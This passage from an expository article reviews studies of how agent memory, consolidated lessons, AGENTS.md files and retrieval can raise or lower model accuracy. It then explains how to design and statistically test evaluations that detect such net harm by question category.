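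*MemBubble* (2026) used 1,000 cases built from real conversations and found that memory widely reduced the variety of models' answers. In the earlier version of *Recalling Too Well*, creative answers matched an irrelevant stored preference 87% to 91% of the time, compared with 47% to 55% when the model received the earlier chat instead. Zep replies that this measure counts an answer as biased if a user asks for a dystopian novel and the model names their favourite one. Such an answer may be predictable, but it isn't wrong, so no comparison with the no-memory baseline would count it as a lost answer.

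## Lessons and instructions that agents keep for themselves

The memories in the last section mostly recorded what users had said. Agents also store lessons from their own work, which the model has to infer. After buying a lamp in a simulated shop, for example, an agent might note that it should choose the colour before clicking "Buy Now".

As the agent attempts a task, the software records its observations, actions and results. The model reads this record, called an episode, and writes a lesson from it. The software stores the lesson and adds it to the prompt for later tasks, and the model may revise it after each one.

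A system can store only the raw episodes, or it can consolidate several of them into a shorter general note. Developers consolidate because raw records keep growing and a general note may help with a task that resembles no single episode. But each rewrite leaves something out, and if the system deletes the episodes afterwards, nobody can check the note against them.

### Lessons drawn from correct solutions

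Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave the model correct solutions to learn from, which ruled out failed attempts as the source of bad lessons. Their puzzles follow the format of ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. Each puzzle combines one of six ways of selecting shapes, such as choosing those inside a frame, with one of seven operations, such as recolouring or mirroring them. The model sees ten example pairs and must write a Python function that produces the right output.

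In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 started with 19 puzzles it had solved without memory. It went through them one at a time with the correct solutions, updating its notes after each. After ten rounds, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles with those notes in the prompt.

The researchers then used a larger set of 33 puzzles and repeated the whole process ten times:

| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved in at least one of ten runs |
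|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Notes after one round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Notes after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The first round of notes hardly changed the average success rate, but it made many puzzles easier and a third of them apparently impossible. With those notes, the model never solved 11 of the 33 puzzles, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. Without memory, those 22 can't have averaged more than 63%, because each of the 33 puzzles had a success rate of at least 50%. By the tenth round, the average on the puzzles the model could still solve had fallen to about 64%, and most of the early benefit was gone.

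### How much of the drop comes from choosing the puzzles

Zhang and colleagues selected the 33 puzzles because GPT-5.4 had solved each of them in at least half of its no-memory runs. The 58.5% baseline apparently comes from those same runs, so the selection effect described earlier makes it somewhat too high. The selection also guarantees the 33 of 33 result. But chance can't explain the 11 puzzles that the model never solved with its notes. Even a puzzle with a true success rate of 30% would go unsolved in ten independent runs only about 3% of the time.

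The drop from 100% on the 19 puzzles is much less secure. Every puzzle outside the set of 33 had a success rate below 50%, and every puzzle inside it had at least 50%. Given the average of 58.5%, no 19 puzzles from this collection can have averaged more than

(33 × 58.5% − 14 × 50%) / 19 ≈ 65%

in the no-memory runs. This assumes that both experiments used the same collection and settings. If so, the model's perfect score on the 19 puzzles was partly luck, and it would have failed about a third of them on a second attempt without any notes. When the researchers repeated that experiment ten times, the model averaged 55.8% with its repeatedly updated notes. Compared with 65%, the loss is at most about 9 points, far less than the 46 points in the original comparison.

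The decline from 55.1% in the first round to 38.5% in the tenth doesn't depend on the no-memory runs, and neither does the comparison between two ways of writing the notes. When GPT-5.4 consolidated all 19 solutions in a single pass, it averaged 70.0% over ten runs, against 55.8% when it updated its notes after each puzzle. The model saw the same solutions both times, so the repeated rewriting must account for the difference.

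### Why repeated updates do more damage

The same pattern appeared in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Notes built up in batches scored 17 to 38 points below notes written from the whole collection at once. Writing separate notes for each type of task worked better than combining all types, and the notes deteriorated faster when batches mixed types.

Zhang and colleagues tried to find out which part of the update causes the damage by restricting what the model could do. These are GPT-5.4's scores on new puzzles after 400 updates, one puzzle at a time:

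| What the model could do when updating its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| No notes: raw solutions in the prompt | 76.6% |

They conclude that rewriting notes in place does the most damage, but the table doesn't clearly support this. Forbidding rewriting, with everything else unchanged, recovered only 6.8 points, about the standard deviation between runs for the first row. Hiding the old notes recovered another 20 points, which suggests that the influence of mistakes in old notes on new ones is the bigger problem. But hiding the old notes didn't help when the model processed eight puzzles at a time, and without seeing them it kept writing duplicates until they overran the context window.

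The notes show how lessons go wrong. First, the model may group episodes that don't belong together. When Zhang and colleagues forced it to consolidate eight new puzzles at every step, it often merged puzzles of different types into one lesson. When they let it keep raw puzzles instead, it could eventually tell the types apart, but its collection covered all six only after 568 examples.

Second, a lesson can lose the conditions under which it applies. In ALFWorld, some tasks require putting an object somewhere, and others require cleaning it first. The more lessons the agent stored about one type, the worse it did on the other. On a series of 15 tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulation of simple science experiments, an agent that consolidated all the tasks into one memory finished 203 points behind one that made fresh notes for each task. A judge model found about five times as many overgeneralised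 notes and about twenty times as many useless ones in the combined memory as in the separate notes.

Third, a lesson may fit only the episodes it came from. In one note on puzzles with two input grids, GPT-5.4 told the solver to recolour every shape in the first grid and copy the second unchanged. This doesn't help with a two-grid puzzle that requires mirroring the shapes, and it could mislead the solver. When the researchers repeatedly gave the model puzzles of a single type, it kept solving exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

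A single bad note can lower an agent's success rate. In WebShop, the simulated online store, one stored workflow led the agent to keep clicking to the next page of results when it should have bought something. Removing that workflow raised the success rate.

### Comparing lessons with the raw episodes

Researchers can test whether consolidation adds anything by giving the model the original episodes instead of the lessons it wrote from them. This control can lead to a different conclusion than the no-memory baseline. On the new puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 38.6% without memory, 43.2% with its repeatedly updated notes and 76.6% with the raw solutions. The notes were slightly better than no memory but gave only a small part of the gain available from the solutions.

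Zhang and colleagues also tested three published methods of consolidation in ALFWorld: ACE, Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) and Dynamic Cheatsheet. These are average success rates over four runs:

| Memory | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 50.5% |
| All past episodes | 91.1% | 81.9% |
| ACE | 75.3% | 60.4% |
| AWM | 69.1% | 46.4% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 57.1% | 48.2% |

The "raw" episodes in this test were summaries of individual attempts, so they had already been compressed once, but never merged. With GPT-5-mini, two of the three methods scored 2 to 4 points lower than the model did without memory. These differences are within the variation between runs, but a developer would still have put effort and tokens into a memory that brought no visible benefit.

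On WebShop, the benefit of AWM notes disappeared as the number of past episodes they were based on grew. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 64% of 50 new shopping tasks with notes based on 8 episodes, but in 20% with notes based on 128, the same as with no memory. The raw episodes remained useful as their number grew.

Raw episodes didn't always work best. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate was 68% without memory, 70% with the best version that used raw episodes, and 74% with ACE.

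Prompt length doesn't seem to explain the losses. Adding unsolved puzzles until the prompt reached about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points, and adding solved ones up to about 730,000 tokens had a similar effect.

### The limits of keeping everything

A simple remedy would be to store every episode and never consolidate. *The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026) presents a system that lets the agent search its own logs, and reports that background consolidation added nothing for strong models. Kumar's own company, Hatchery, published the result, but it agrees with the puzzle experiments.

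Whether old logs help depends on what else the agent has. The software developer theahura, who had built a product around saved transcripts, reports in *Agentics* (2026) that searching them gave no benefit on programming tasks when the agent also had other sources of context. A codebase already contains the results of past work, so a transcript of that work may add little.

Raw records can also make a model perform worse than it would with no memory, as they did for He and colleagues' small Qwen model on WebShop. Stale facts can have the same effect. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a test in which facts were later reversed. An agent that only added memories scored 0.21, while one without memory scored 0.31.

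A system can consolidate its memories and still keep the raw record. Jarmak recommends a permanent log that the software never edits and a separate set of notes derived from it, each with a pointer to its source. If the notes deteriorate, the system can discard them and write new ones from the log. Some products partly follow this pattern. According to the newsletter Agentic AI, Anthropic's "dreams" feature reads an existing memory and up to 100 past sessions, then writes its revised notes to a new store without changing the old one. A bad revision can therefore be reversed if someone notices it.

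### Agents that decide for themselves what to keep

Perhaps the problem is that researchers impose a fixed routine, and a capable agent would manage its memory better if left to it. Zhang and colleagues gave four newer models full control over their notes through OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, and tested them on 50 puzzles at intervals:

| Model | No memory | Highest score | After 400 steps |
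|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models' scores rose and then fell. Part of this pattern is an artefact of picking the highest of several noisy scores, since the last score will usually be lower even if nothing has changed. GPT-5.5's rise of 2 points is a single puzzle. Comparing the first and last columns avoids this problem. After 400 steps, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek were 10 points worse than with no memory, GLM was level, and Claude was 8 points better. With 50 puzzles, 10 points is five puzzles, so the evidence of net harm is suggestive for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek and absent for GLM and Claude. The evidence that more experience stopped helping is stronger, because GLM and DeepSeek each fell 22 points from their peaks.

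In a wider test of seven memory frameworks, including Mem0, Letta and LangMem, each framework's score fell from its peak in at least one setting. Chance variation in scores would probably produce such a fall even if the memory neither improved nor deteriorated. A few of the declines are too large to dismiss, such as ACE's 50-point drop in AppWorld with GPT-5.4-mini.

The researchers also let GPT-5.4 choose whether to keep each puzzle raw or consolidate it. It kept most of them raw, and the raw puzzles accounted for nearly all the benefit. But letting the model choose wasn't reliably better than forcing it to consolidate. In ten repeated runs, the model with a choice scored 5.8 points higher when it handled one puzzle at a time, 8.0 points lower with batches of eight and 3.6 points lower with batches of 32.

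Warning the model about its notes did help. Zhang and colleagues used GEPA, a program that searches for better prompts, to find one for a model whose memory had deteriorated after ten rounds, and accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The winning prompt told the model to work out the rule from the examples first and treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint, so the improvement came largely from relying less on the memory.

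### Notes that repeat a mistake

The puzzle experiments supplied correct solutions, but an agent at work often has to guess whether what it has learned is true. If it saves a false lesson, it may follow that lesson in every later session. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent repeatedly went the wrong way because of an incorrect note about a location, until a background process reviewed the agent's past activity and corrected the note.

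Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) compares how two of the company's models took notes while playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. Illingworth's *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (2026) reports that one model kept 413 memory files and won one badge, while the other kept nine files and won four badges. Lorica gives the second model's file count as ten, and adds that this model was newer and saved plans and tested rules, while the older one saved much that it could already see on the screen.

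The newer model probably plays better regardless of its notes, so the comparison doesn't show that keeping fewer notes improves play. Separating the two effects would require giving the older model the newer one's notes, or running both without memory. The comparison is better evidence of what capable models store than of how much their notes help.

The benchmark Continual-ARC comes closer to measuring the effect. Its grid puzzles return after a delay with new inputs, so an agent can reuse its old method but not its old answer. Wrong submissions and requested demonstrations count against the agent, and good notes should reduce that penalty when a puzzle returns. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post about the results, reports that hermes-agent loaded its stored skills on practically every return but reduced its penalty by almost nothing, because the skills contained only general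 advice.

The agent did worse when it received a note naming the specific puzzle, solving 52% of those 46 returns and 81% of the other 129. The notes may have misled it, or it may have written more notes about puzzles it had found hard. Runs with memory switched off give better evidence about its behaviour. At a low effort setting, the agent ran code 2.7 times per puzzle with memory and 15.4 times without it. It seems to have tested its ideas less when it had notes to consult, much as the models in MemTrapBench stuck with methods from earlier problems.

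### Where stored experience helps

None of this means that agents should work without notes. The strongest evidence on the other side comes from another of Anthropic's experiments, which Park (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, summarises in Korean. An agent answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each answer it learns the correct one and can write notes, and the next question starts a new session in which only those notes remain. These are the average scores:

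| Model | No memory | With its own notes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |

These are large gains over a proper no-memory baseline, but the task suits memory well. Every question concerns the same database, so a note about how its tables are related remains relevant, and the agent receives the correct answer before it writes any notes. An agent that moves between unrelated tasks and never finds out whether it was right has neither advantage.

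The gains in other tests also depend on the task and the model. Waseem and colleagues tested three memory systems, and all three raised the average score on shopping tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that raw episodes raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate in ALFWorld by nearly 40 points.

What an agent stores seems to matter more than whether it stores anything. On Continual-ARC, agents told to keep one working program for each puzzle saved between 17% and 62% of the cost that learning could have avoided. A program is less likely than a written lesson to turn into vague advice, and the agent can check it by running it. Instructions can also make up for a weaker model's poor use of memory. In one experiment that Lorica describes, more explicit guidance on using memory raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641. Stronger models often did better with broad goals, so instructions written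 for one model may need revision for the next.

### Standing instructions for coding agents

Agents load some notes at the start of every session, whatever the task. The most common example is an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in a software repository, which describes the code and contains instructions for coding agents working on it. More than 60,000 public repositories contain one. Developers write some of these files by hand, and many coding agents have a command that makes the model write one. Because agents load the file without checking whether it is relevant, any harm it does can affect every task.

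Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested such files in February 2026. They used 300 programming tasks from well-known repositories without these files, known as SWE-bench Lite, and 138 new tasks, called CTXBench, from 12 smaller repositories whose developers had written one. Four coding agents attempted each task once per condition, and an attempt succeeded only if the resulting code passed every test. The average changes relative to having no file were:

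| File | Success rate | Steps per task | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model, SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 points | +2.5 | +20% |
| Written by the model, CTXBench | −2 points | +3.9 | +23% |
| Written by developers, CTXBench | +2.4 points | +3.4 | +19% |

None of the changes in success rate is statistically significant, with p-values between 0.21 and 0.87, but the developers' files did significantly better than the model's own (p = 0.038). The model-written files clearly added cost, with no visible improvement in success rate on these tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving them out for now, and limiting handwritten files to necessary instructions that the agent can't find elsewhere in the repository.

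Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller but more controlled test in July, with newer models. Claude Code and Codex attempted up to 17 tasks from three repositories, three times in each condition, for 288 evaluated runs in all:

| What the agent received | Claude Code: passed | Codex: passed |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| The whole file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
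| A wiki it could consult | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Khatri found no measurable effect on correctness, and estimates that any effect is below 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex. Those bounds deserve little weight, because Khatri calculates that an experiment of this size would miss a true 30-point difference more than 40% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. Repeating the same few tasks would help much less than adding new ones.

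In both studies, the files had little visible effect on correctness, but the results for effort differed. Codex made about 32 tool calls per task in all three of Khatri's conditions. On one repository, Claude Code finished about 24% faster with the file than without it. That file included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes, and Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt with the warning and 3.7 times without it. This result is tentative because it comes from only five tasks.

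Khatri suggests that studies reach different conclusions because a task that is borderline for one agent may be trivial or impossible for another, and only borderline tasks can show an effect. Six of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted were borderline for just one of them. This may explain some disagreements, but it doesn't fit the February study well. Khatri describes that study as a test of Claude agents, but three of its four agents used other companies' models.

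A simpler explanation is the content of the files. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents generally follow the instructions, which led to more testing and exploration. Instructions to check thoroughly will therefore make an agent do more work, while instructions to avoid a slow command will save some. Khatri also selected repositories whose files met a quality standard, whereas the February study included files that the models had generated.

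Following instructions doesn't make an agent better at the work itself. Khatri examined attempts that failed only a few tests and found mostly errors of design or execution. In one, the software was supposed to refresh a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge of the repository. That distinction may be too strict, since a developer who anticipated the problem could have put the preferred approach in the file.

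A standing instruction can also outlast its usefulness. Illingworth told an AI research tool to collect only peer-reviewed work and found months later that it had been leaving out some of the most useful new material in the field. The tool never reported an error, because it was doing what the instruction said. Illingworth became suspicious only after colleagues kept sending papers that the tool should have found. Those papers provided an accidental comparison with a search that didn't use the rule.

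## Finding the kinds of question on which memory does net harm

Illingworth discovered the outdated rule by accident. To find such faults deliberately, a developer has to compare answers with and without memory separately for each kind of question. An overall score can rise while some kinds of question get worse:

| Kind of question | Number | Right without memory | Right with memory | Change in right answers |
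|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own history | 600 | 5% | 60% | +330 |
| General knowledge | 300 | 90% | 80% | −30 |
| Facts that have changed | 100 | 70% | 45% | −25 |
| All | 1,000 | 37.0% | 64.5% | +275 |

In this invented example, memory raises overall accuracy by 27.5 points but lowers accuracy on two of the three kinds of question. The overall figure also depends on the mix of questions. With 100 questions about the user's history, 800 general ones and 100 about changed facts, the same accuracy on each kind would give 79.5% overall without memory and 74.5% with it.

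Chen and Paracha (2026) report a similar pattern in *Leto*, a paper about their own memory system. They tested several systems on MemoryArena, a set of long tasks in five areas. Mem0 raised the average progress score from 23.4% to 27.0%. The score rose from 44.8% to 59.7% in physics but fell from 44.2% to 41.6% in shopping.

### Why the usual benchmarks show little harm

Adding memory can turn few right answers wrong on LongMemEval or LoCoMo, because models get few right without it. LoCoMo is a set of questions about ten long conversations between pairs of speakers. Without memory, Chen and Paracha's model correctly answered 4.55% of 1,540 LoCoMo questions and 6.40% of the 500 LongMemEval questions. *MemDelta* (2026), which compares memory methods under matched conditions, reports a no-memory score of 2.2% on 500 questions.

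Such low baselines make harm look negligible as a share of all questions. On LoCoMo, adding the memory system Memobase turned correct answers into wrong ones on only 2.0% of the questions. But those 31 questions were 44% of the 70 that the model had answered correctly without memory. Some of the 70 were probably lucky guesses that the model could have missed on a second run even without memory.

A benchmark's design can also prevent it from showing harm. *IFCMemoryBench* (Du, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that answer questions about digital models of buildings, using project details from earlier chats. It leaves out every question that an agent could answer from the building model alone. Without memory, its agent got none of the remaining 143 questions fully right, so adding memory could not turn a fully right answer into a wrong one.

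The main exception is abstention questions, which ask about something the user never mentioned. LongMemEval has 30 of them, and *MemFit* (2026) lists them as 12 of one type and six each of three others, too few to analyse by type. Chen and Paracha's model got all 30 right without memory, since a model with no history has good reason to decline. They made up 30 of its 32 right answers on the whole benchmark:

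| Memory | Right overall | Abstention questions right | Lost answers on all 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 30 of 30 | – |
| Full history | 51.6% | 20 of 30 | 10 |
| Plain retrieval | 66.4% | 24 of 30 | 6 |
| Mem0 | 69.2% | 22 of 30 | 8 |
| Zep | 48.0% | 22 of 30 | 8 |
| Memobase | 15.0% | 28 of 30 | 3 |
| Leto | 73.2% | 19 of 30 | 11 |

Every abstention question that a model gets wrong with memory counts as a lost answer here, and these account for all the losses in the table except one of Memobase's. Leto has the highest overall accuracy but also the most lost answers. Its gap to Mem0 on abstention is only three questions out of 30, however, and may be due to chance.

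LoCoMo has another 446 questions designed to test refusal, but many evaluations leave them out, partly because of scoring problems. Tanguturi (2026) found in *ATANT v1.1* that 444 of them have an empty reference answer, and that a scoring script distributed with Mem0 marks every reply to such questions wrong. Tanguturi's company has a rival benchmark, but the script is public, so readers can check how it scores these questions. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026), a study of memory compression, excludes the questions because its scoring rule accepts any reply that no information is available, so a system could gain points by deleting memories. Reporting the refusal score next to the score on answerable questions would expose that strategy. Leaving the questions out removes the part of LoCoMo where a model without memory should do best.

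Harm from memory is easier to see when the model often succeeds without it. PERMA tests whether an agent completes tasks in line with a user's preferences. On 157 tasks that involve several parts of the user's life, Chen and Paracha's agent completed 60.5% without memory. With the memory system Letta, it completed 18 tasks it had failed without memory but failed 27 it had completed. With Leto, the corresponding numbers were 29 and 10.

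### Choosing the questions and fixing the categories

A test for harm therefore needs many questions that the model can answer without memory. To show how much accuracy the model would lose with memory switched off, it also needs enough questions that require memory. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), which looked for memories that help with one task and harm another, had too few questions that the model could answer without memory. Memories containing the answer spoiled two of the 16 answers that were right without them (12.5%). With so few cases, the study could have detected harm only if these memories had spoiled at least 44% of those answers.

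The next step is to sort the questions into categories before running the test. Useful categories are based on both the question and the store, such as whether the answer depends on the user, whether it may have changed, and whether the store contains something that merely resembles it. The four scenarios in MemTrapBench are another starting point.

Fixing the categories in advance matters because anyone who searches the results for the worst group will always find one. If memory has no effect in any of 20 independent categories, there is still a 64% chance that at least one shows a difference with p below 0.05, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. When an unexpected pattern appears, the developer can test it again on newly written questions of the same kind.

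The wording of a question can matter as much as its subject. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an offline medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Ren asked it about the same pregnant patient twice, once describing "severe nausea" and once using the clinical term, hyperemesis gravidarum. With the everyday wording, the assistant retrieved a treatment section and named several drugs. With the clinical term, it retrieved a definition and a student exercise, among other things, and mentioned only "an antiemetic". A test that uses only textbook terms, or only everyday ones, could miss a difference like this.

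### What each version of the prompt reveals

Comparing the finished system with no memory shows whether a category loses accuracy. To find out why, a developer needs two more conditions, or arms:

| Arm | What the reader receives | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | The question alone | The baseline |
| Irrelevant text | Memories of similar length from another user or task | Harm that any added text would cause |
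| Correct memory | Only the stored facts that the answer needs | Whether the reader can use the right memory |
| Full system | Whatever the system stores and retrieves | The net effect in use |

The irrelevant-text control can change the conclusion. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, memories taken from random other tasks turned 14.5% of right answers wrong, slightly more than the 12.5% for memories that contained the answer. Without this control, the 12.5% might have looked like harm caused by the memories' content.

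A general question, such as what the capital of Australia is, needs no memory, so the correct-memory arm is identical to the baseline. The arm is more useful for questions about facts that have changed. If the model scores 70% on these without memory, 45% with the full system and 95% with only the current fact, it can use the right memory, and the problem is what the system stored or retrieved. If it also scores 45% with only the current fact, the problem is how it reads or applies that fact.

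Everything else, including the model, scoring and instructions, should stay the same across the arms. Fasolino's test showed how an unmatched instruction can distort the baseline. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) have a milder version of this problem in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*. They write that both conditions used the same prompt template, but the printed prompts differ. With memory, the model is told to say if the information is insufficient "but still try your best". Without memory, it is told to try to answer from general knowledge, but it is also given a sentence to use for declining. This could make the model decline more often without memory, which would make memory look more helpful.

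*MemDelta* uses a fixed prompt template and a new, empty store for each question. This makes a fair comparison easier because one question's memories can't affect another, but it also leaves out the harm that unrelated memories can cause for real users. A developer testing a live product should include at least one large store full of unrelated memories.

### Testing whether a loss is real

Suppose memory loses 30 answers in one category and rescues 5. McNemar's test compares these two numbers and ignores the questions whose result didn't change. If memory had no effect, each changed answer would be equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right, like a coin toss. The exact p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 5 in 35 tosses:

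p = 2 × [C(35,0) + C(35,1) + … + C(35,5)] / 2³⁵

= 2 × 384,168 / 34,359,738,368 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁵

C(35,i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 35 changed answers were rescued, and the factor of 2 covers equally uneven splits in the other direction. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 45,000 tests.

The test must include every question in the category. If the developer keeps only the questions that the model answered correctly in the baseline run, there are no wrong answers for memory to correct. This also brings back the selection effect described earlier, unless the developer uses a separate run to choose the questions.

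The exact test also shows how little a small study can detect. In *Structured Clinical Memory as Context for Probabilistic Decision Models* (2026), adding memory raised the number of right answers from 108 to 112 out of 120. Only six answers changed, so memory must have corrected five and made one wrong. The p-value is 2 × 7/64, or about 0.22, and the paper notes that the test has low power.

Even if memory corrects no wrong answers, it must turn at least six right answers wrong to bring p below 0.05. If it does this to 5% of right answers, a category needs about 185 questions that the model answers correctly without memory to have a 90% chance of showing six such losses. It needs more if memory also corrects some wrong answers or if the developer tests many categories.

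### Allowing for many categories and related questions

Holm's correction adjusts for the number of tests. The developer sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With ten categories, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.005, and the p-value for the 30-to-5 result is well below that.

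Correcting for multiple comparisons can make a result that looks convincing on its own no longer significant. Waseem and colleagues tested three memory systems against using no memory at each of six steps in a shopping task, making 18 comparisons. At the fourth purchase, Acontext seemed to help (p = 0.029), but Holm's correction raised the p-value to 0.378. Mem0's gain at the same step remained significant, with its p-value rising from 0.002 to 0.033.

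Mem0's loss in shopping needs the same caution, because it may be real but Chen and Paracha's tests don't establish it. Over 900 purchases, adding Mem0 made 104 right ones wrong and 70 wrong ones right, which gives a p-value of about 0.01 if every purchase is independent. But Chen and Paracha tested six rival systems in five areas, and with 30 comparisons the smallest p-value would need to be at most 0.0017 to be significant at the 5% level. The purchases may not be independent either, because they came in chains of six and one bad memory could have spoiled several.

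Related questions are a problem in LoCoMo too. According to *Causal Memory Policy* (2026), at least two questions depend on the same memory in 750 of 1,425 cases. If a system stores one of those memories wrongly, it may answer several questions wrongly, and McNemar's test will count each error as independent evidence. One remedy is to average within each group of related questions before testing. Waseem and colleagues did this with 1,440 results from three models, four memory conditions, 40 tasks and three runs. For each comparison, they averaged over runs and models, then tested the 40 paired differences, one per task.

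Memory may have the same effect on two categories even if only one shows a significant loss, since the other may have had fewer questions. To claim that the effects differ, the developer has to test the difference between them. Waseem and colleagues did this for the three models and found that the effect of memory varied significantly among them (p = 0.0018). The variation was no longer significant when they left out GPT-5.5, which had gained the most.

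It also helps to check whether each new error matches the memory. *Memadapter* separates answers that changed to the value the memory suggested from those that changed to something unrelated. If the assistant replaces "Canberra" with "Sydney" after reading the Harbour Street note, the note is the likely cause, but if it answers "Perth", the cause may be the extra text or chance.

### Popular and obscure subjects

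In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023), an influential early test of this kind, Mallen, Asai and colleagues generated about 14,000 questions from a public database of facts and measured each subject's popularity by visits to its Wikipedia page. Retrieval helped most with questions about obscure subjects. It could reduce accuracy on questions about popular subjects, because the models could often answer those correctly without it.

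With a version of GPT-3, retrieval changed 17% of all answers from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong. The top passage contained the answer for 42% of all questions but for only 14% of those that went from right to wrong, which suggests that many of these errors came from failed searches.

Popularity, however, is only a proxy for what a model can answer from its training, and current models can answer far more than GPT-3 could. Popularity also doesn't reliably protect an answer from misleading text. In Jeripity Venkata's test, most of the newer models repeated a false sentence about a famous subject nearly as often as one about an obscure subject. A developer can now measure how accurately a model answers each category of question without memory, instead of estimating this from popularity.

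### Medical guidance and stronger models

Ren's medical assistant searches 87 guideline documents, adds the three best passages to the prompt and answers with Gemma 4 E4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that fits on a phone. On 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya, Ren measured the share of an expert's key facts that each answer included. Retrieval lowered the score from 0.178 to 0.126. A better prompt raised both scores, but retrieval still lowered the result from 0.328 to 0.279.

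Retrieval hurt larger models more. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions whose answers are graded against doctors' criteria, it lowered the score by 0.01 for the 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.10 for a 33-billion-parameter model. The 0.10 loss is substantial, since the best models in the comparison scored only about 0.27 without retrieval.

One likely explanation, which follows from Pandey's formula, is that a stronger model answers more questions correctly without retrieval, so retrieval can improve fewer answers and spoil more. Another possibility is that larger models write fuller answers without retrieval but keep closer to the passages when given them, leaving out details that the graders reward. Ren doesn't test these explanations separately.

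Retrieval can still help strong models. GPT-5.4 gained 66 points in Do Rosario and colleagues' test, where it knew few of the answers and the collection contained nearly all of them. In another test, Ren gave the medical assistant 23,241 multiple-choice questions, many of them on subjects outside its guidelines. Accuracy fell from 53.7% without retrieval to 51.9% with it. This test used an older search model, but it shows why questions outside the collection's subject should have their own category.

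### Shopping tasks, by model and step

In Waseem and colleagues' shopping tasks, the gains described earlier (from 0.238 to about 0.31 with Mem0 or Hindsight) varied by purchase. Mem0 helped significantly at the second, fourth and sixth purchases, and Hindsight at the second and fourth. Neither made a clear difference at the first, when there was nothing useful to remember. Even with memory, the models completed all six purchases in fewer than 1.5% of attempts.

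The gains also varied by model. Mem0 helped GPT-5.5 but not Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell in between with a gain of 0.072. The other two systems didn't reliably help Gemini either, changing its score by +0.026 (Hindsight) and +0.004 (Acontext). A change near zero could mean that memory rarely affected Gemini's choices or that lost and rescued purchases cancelled out, so these results aren't evidence of harm. Waseem and colleagues report average progress and don't count lost and rescued purchases separately.

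Chen and Paracha used shopping tasks from the same benchmark and found that adding Mem0 turned more successful purchases into failures than failures into successes. Their agent seems to have used GPT-5-mini, and Waseem and colleagues wrote their own software and scoring. Either difference could explain why the same memory system helped in one study and appeared to hurt in the other, so a developer can't rely on published results for a different combination of model and software.

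### Locating the faulty stage

Once a category shows a real loss, the developer can trace individual answers through the memory system. Garg, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MemFail*, do this in a fixed order. For each fact that an answer needs, a judge model checks whether:

1. the store contains any trace of the fact
2. the stored version keeps its important details
3. the search returned it
4. the reader used it correctly

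The first check to fail determines the cause. In one example, a character named Thorne builds clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The memory system stored his hobby and his motivation chart but not the threshold. Asked whether Thorne would build one at 5 out of 10, the model replied "Probably not a full new build", when the right answer was a plain no. The judge classified this as a summary error because the model never received the threshold. On a sample of 100 questions, the judge's classifications agreed with human ones in 98.4% of cases.

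Across four memory systems, most failures came from lost detail or incomplete search. Mem0 also failed to store many details from longer texts. A stronger model inside the memory system didn't generally help and sometimes wrote longer notes that made the results worse. Storing the original text removed summary errors but made it harder to retrieve several scattered facts together.

These checks suit questions that need a memory, but an answer may be lost because the system returned something the question didn't need. One MemFail task comes closer to this situation. The store describes Yuki Tanaka's shellfish allergy, and the question asks whether Noah Brooks eats shellfish. A model with no memory should say it doesn't know. When the search returned more memories, the model sometimes said it didn't remember the person in the question and then answered from someone else's habits.

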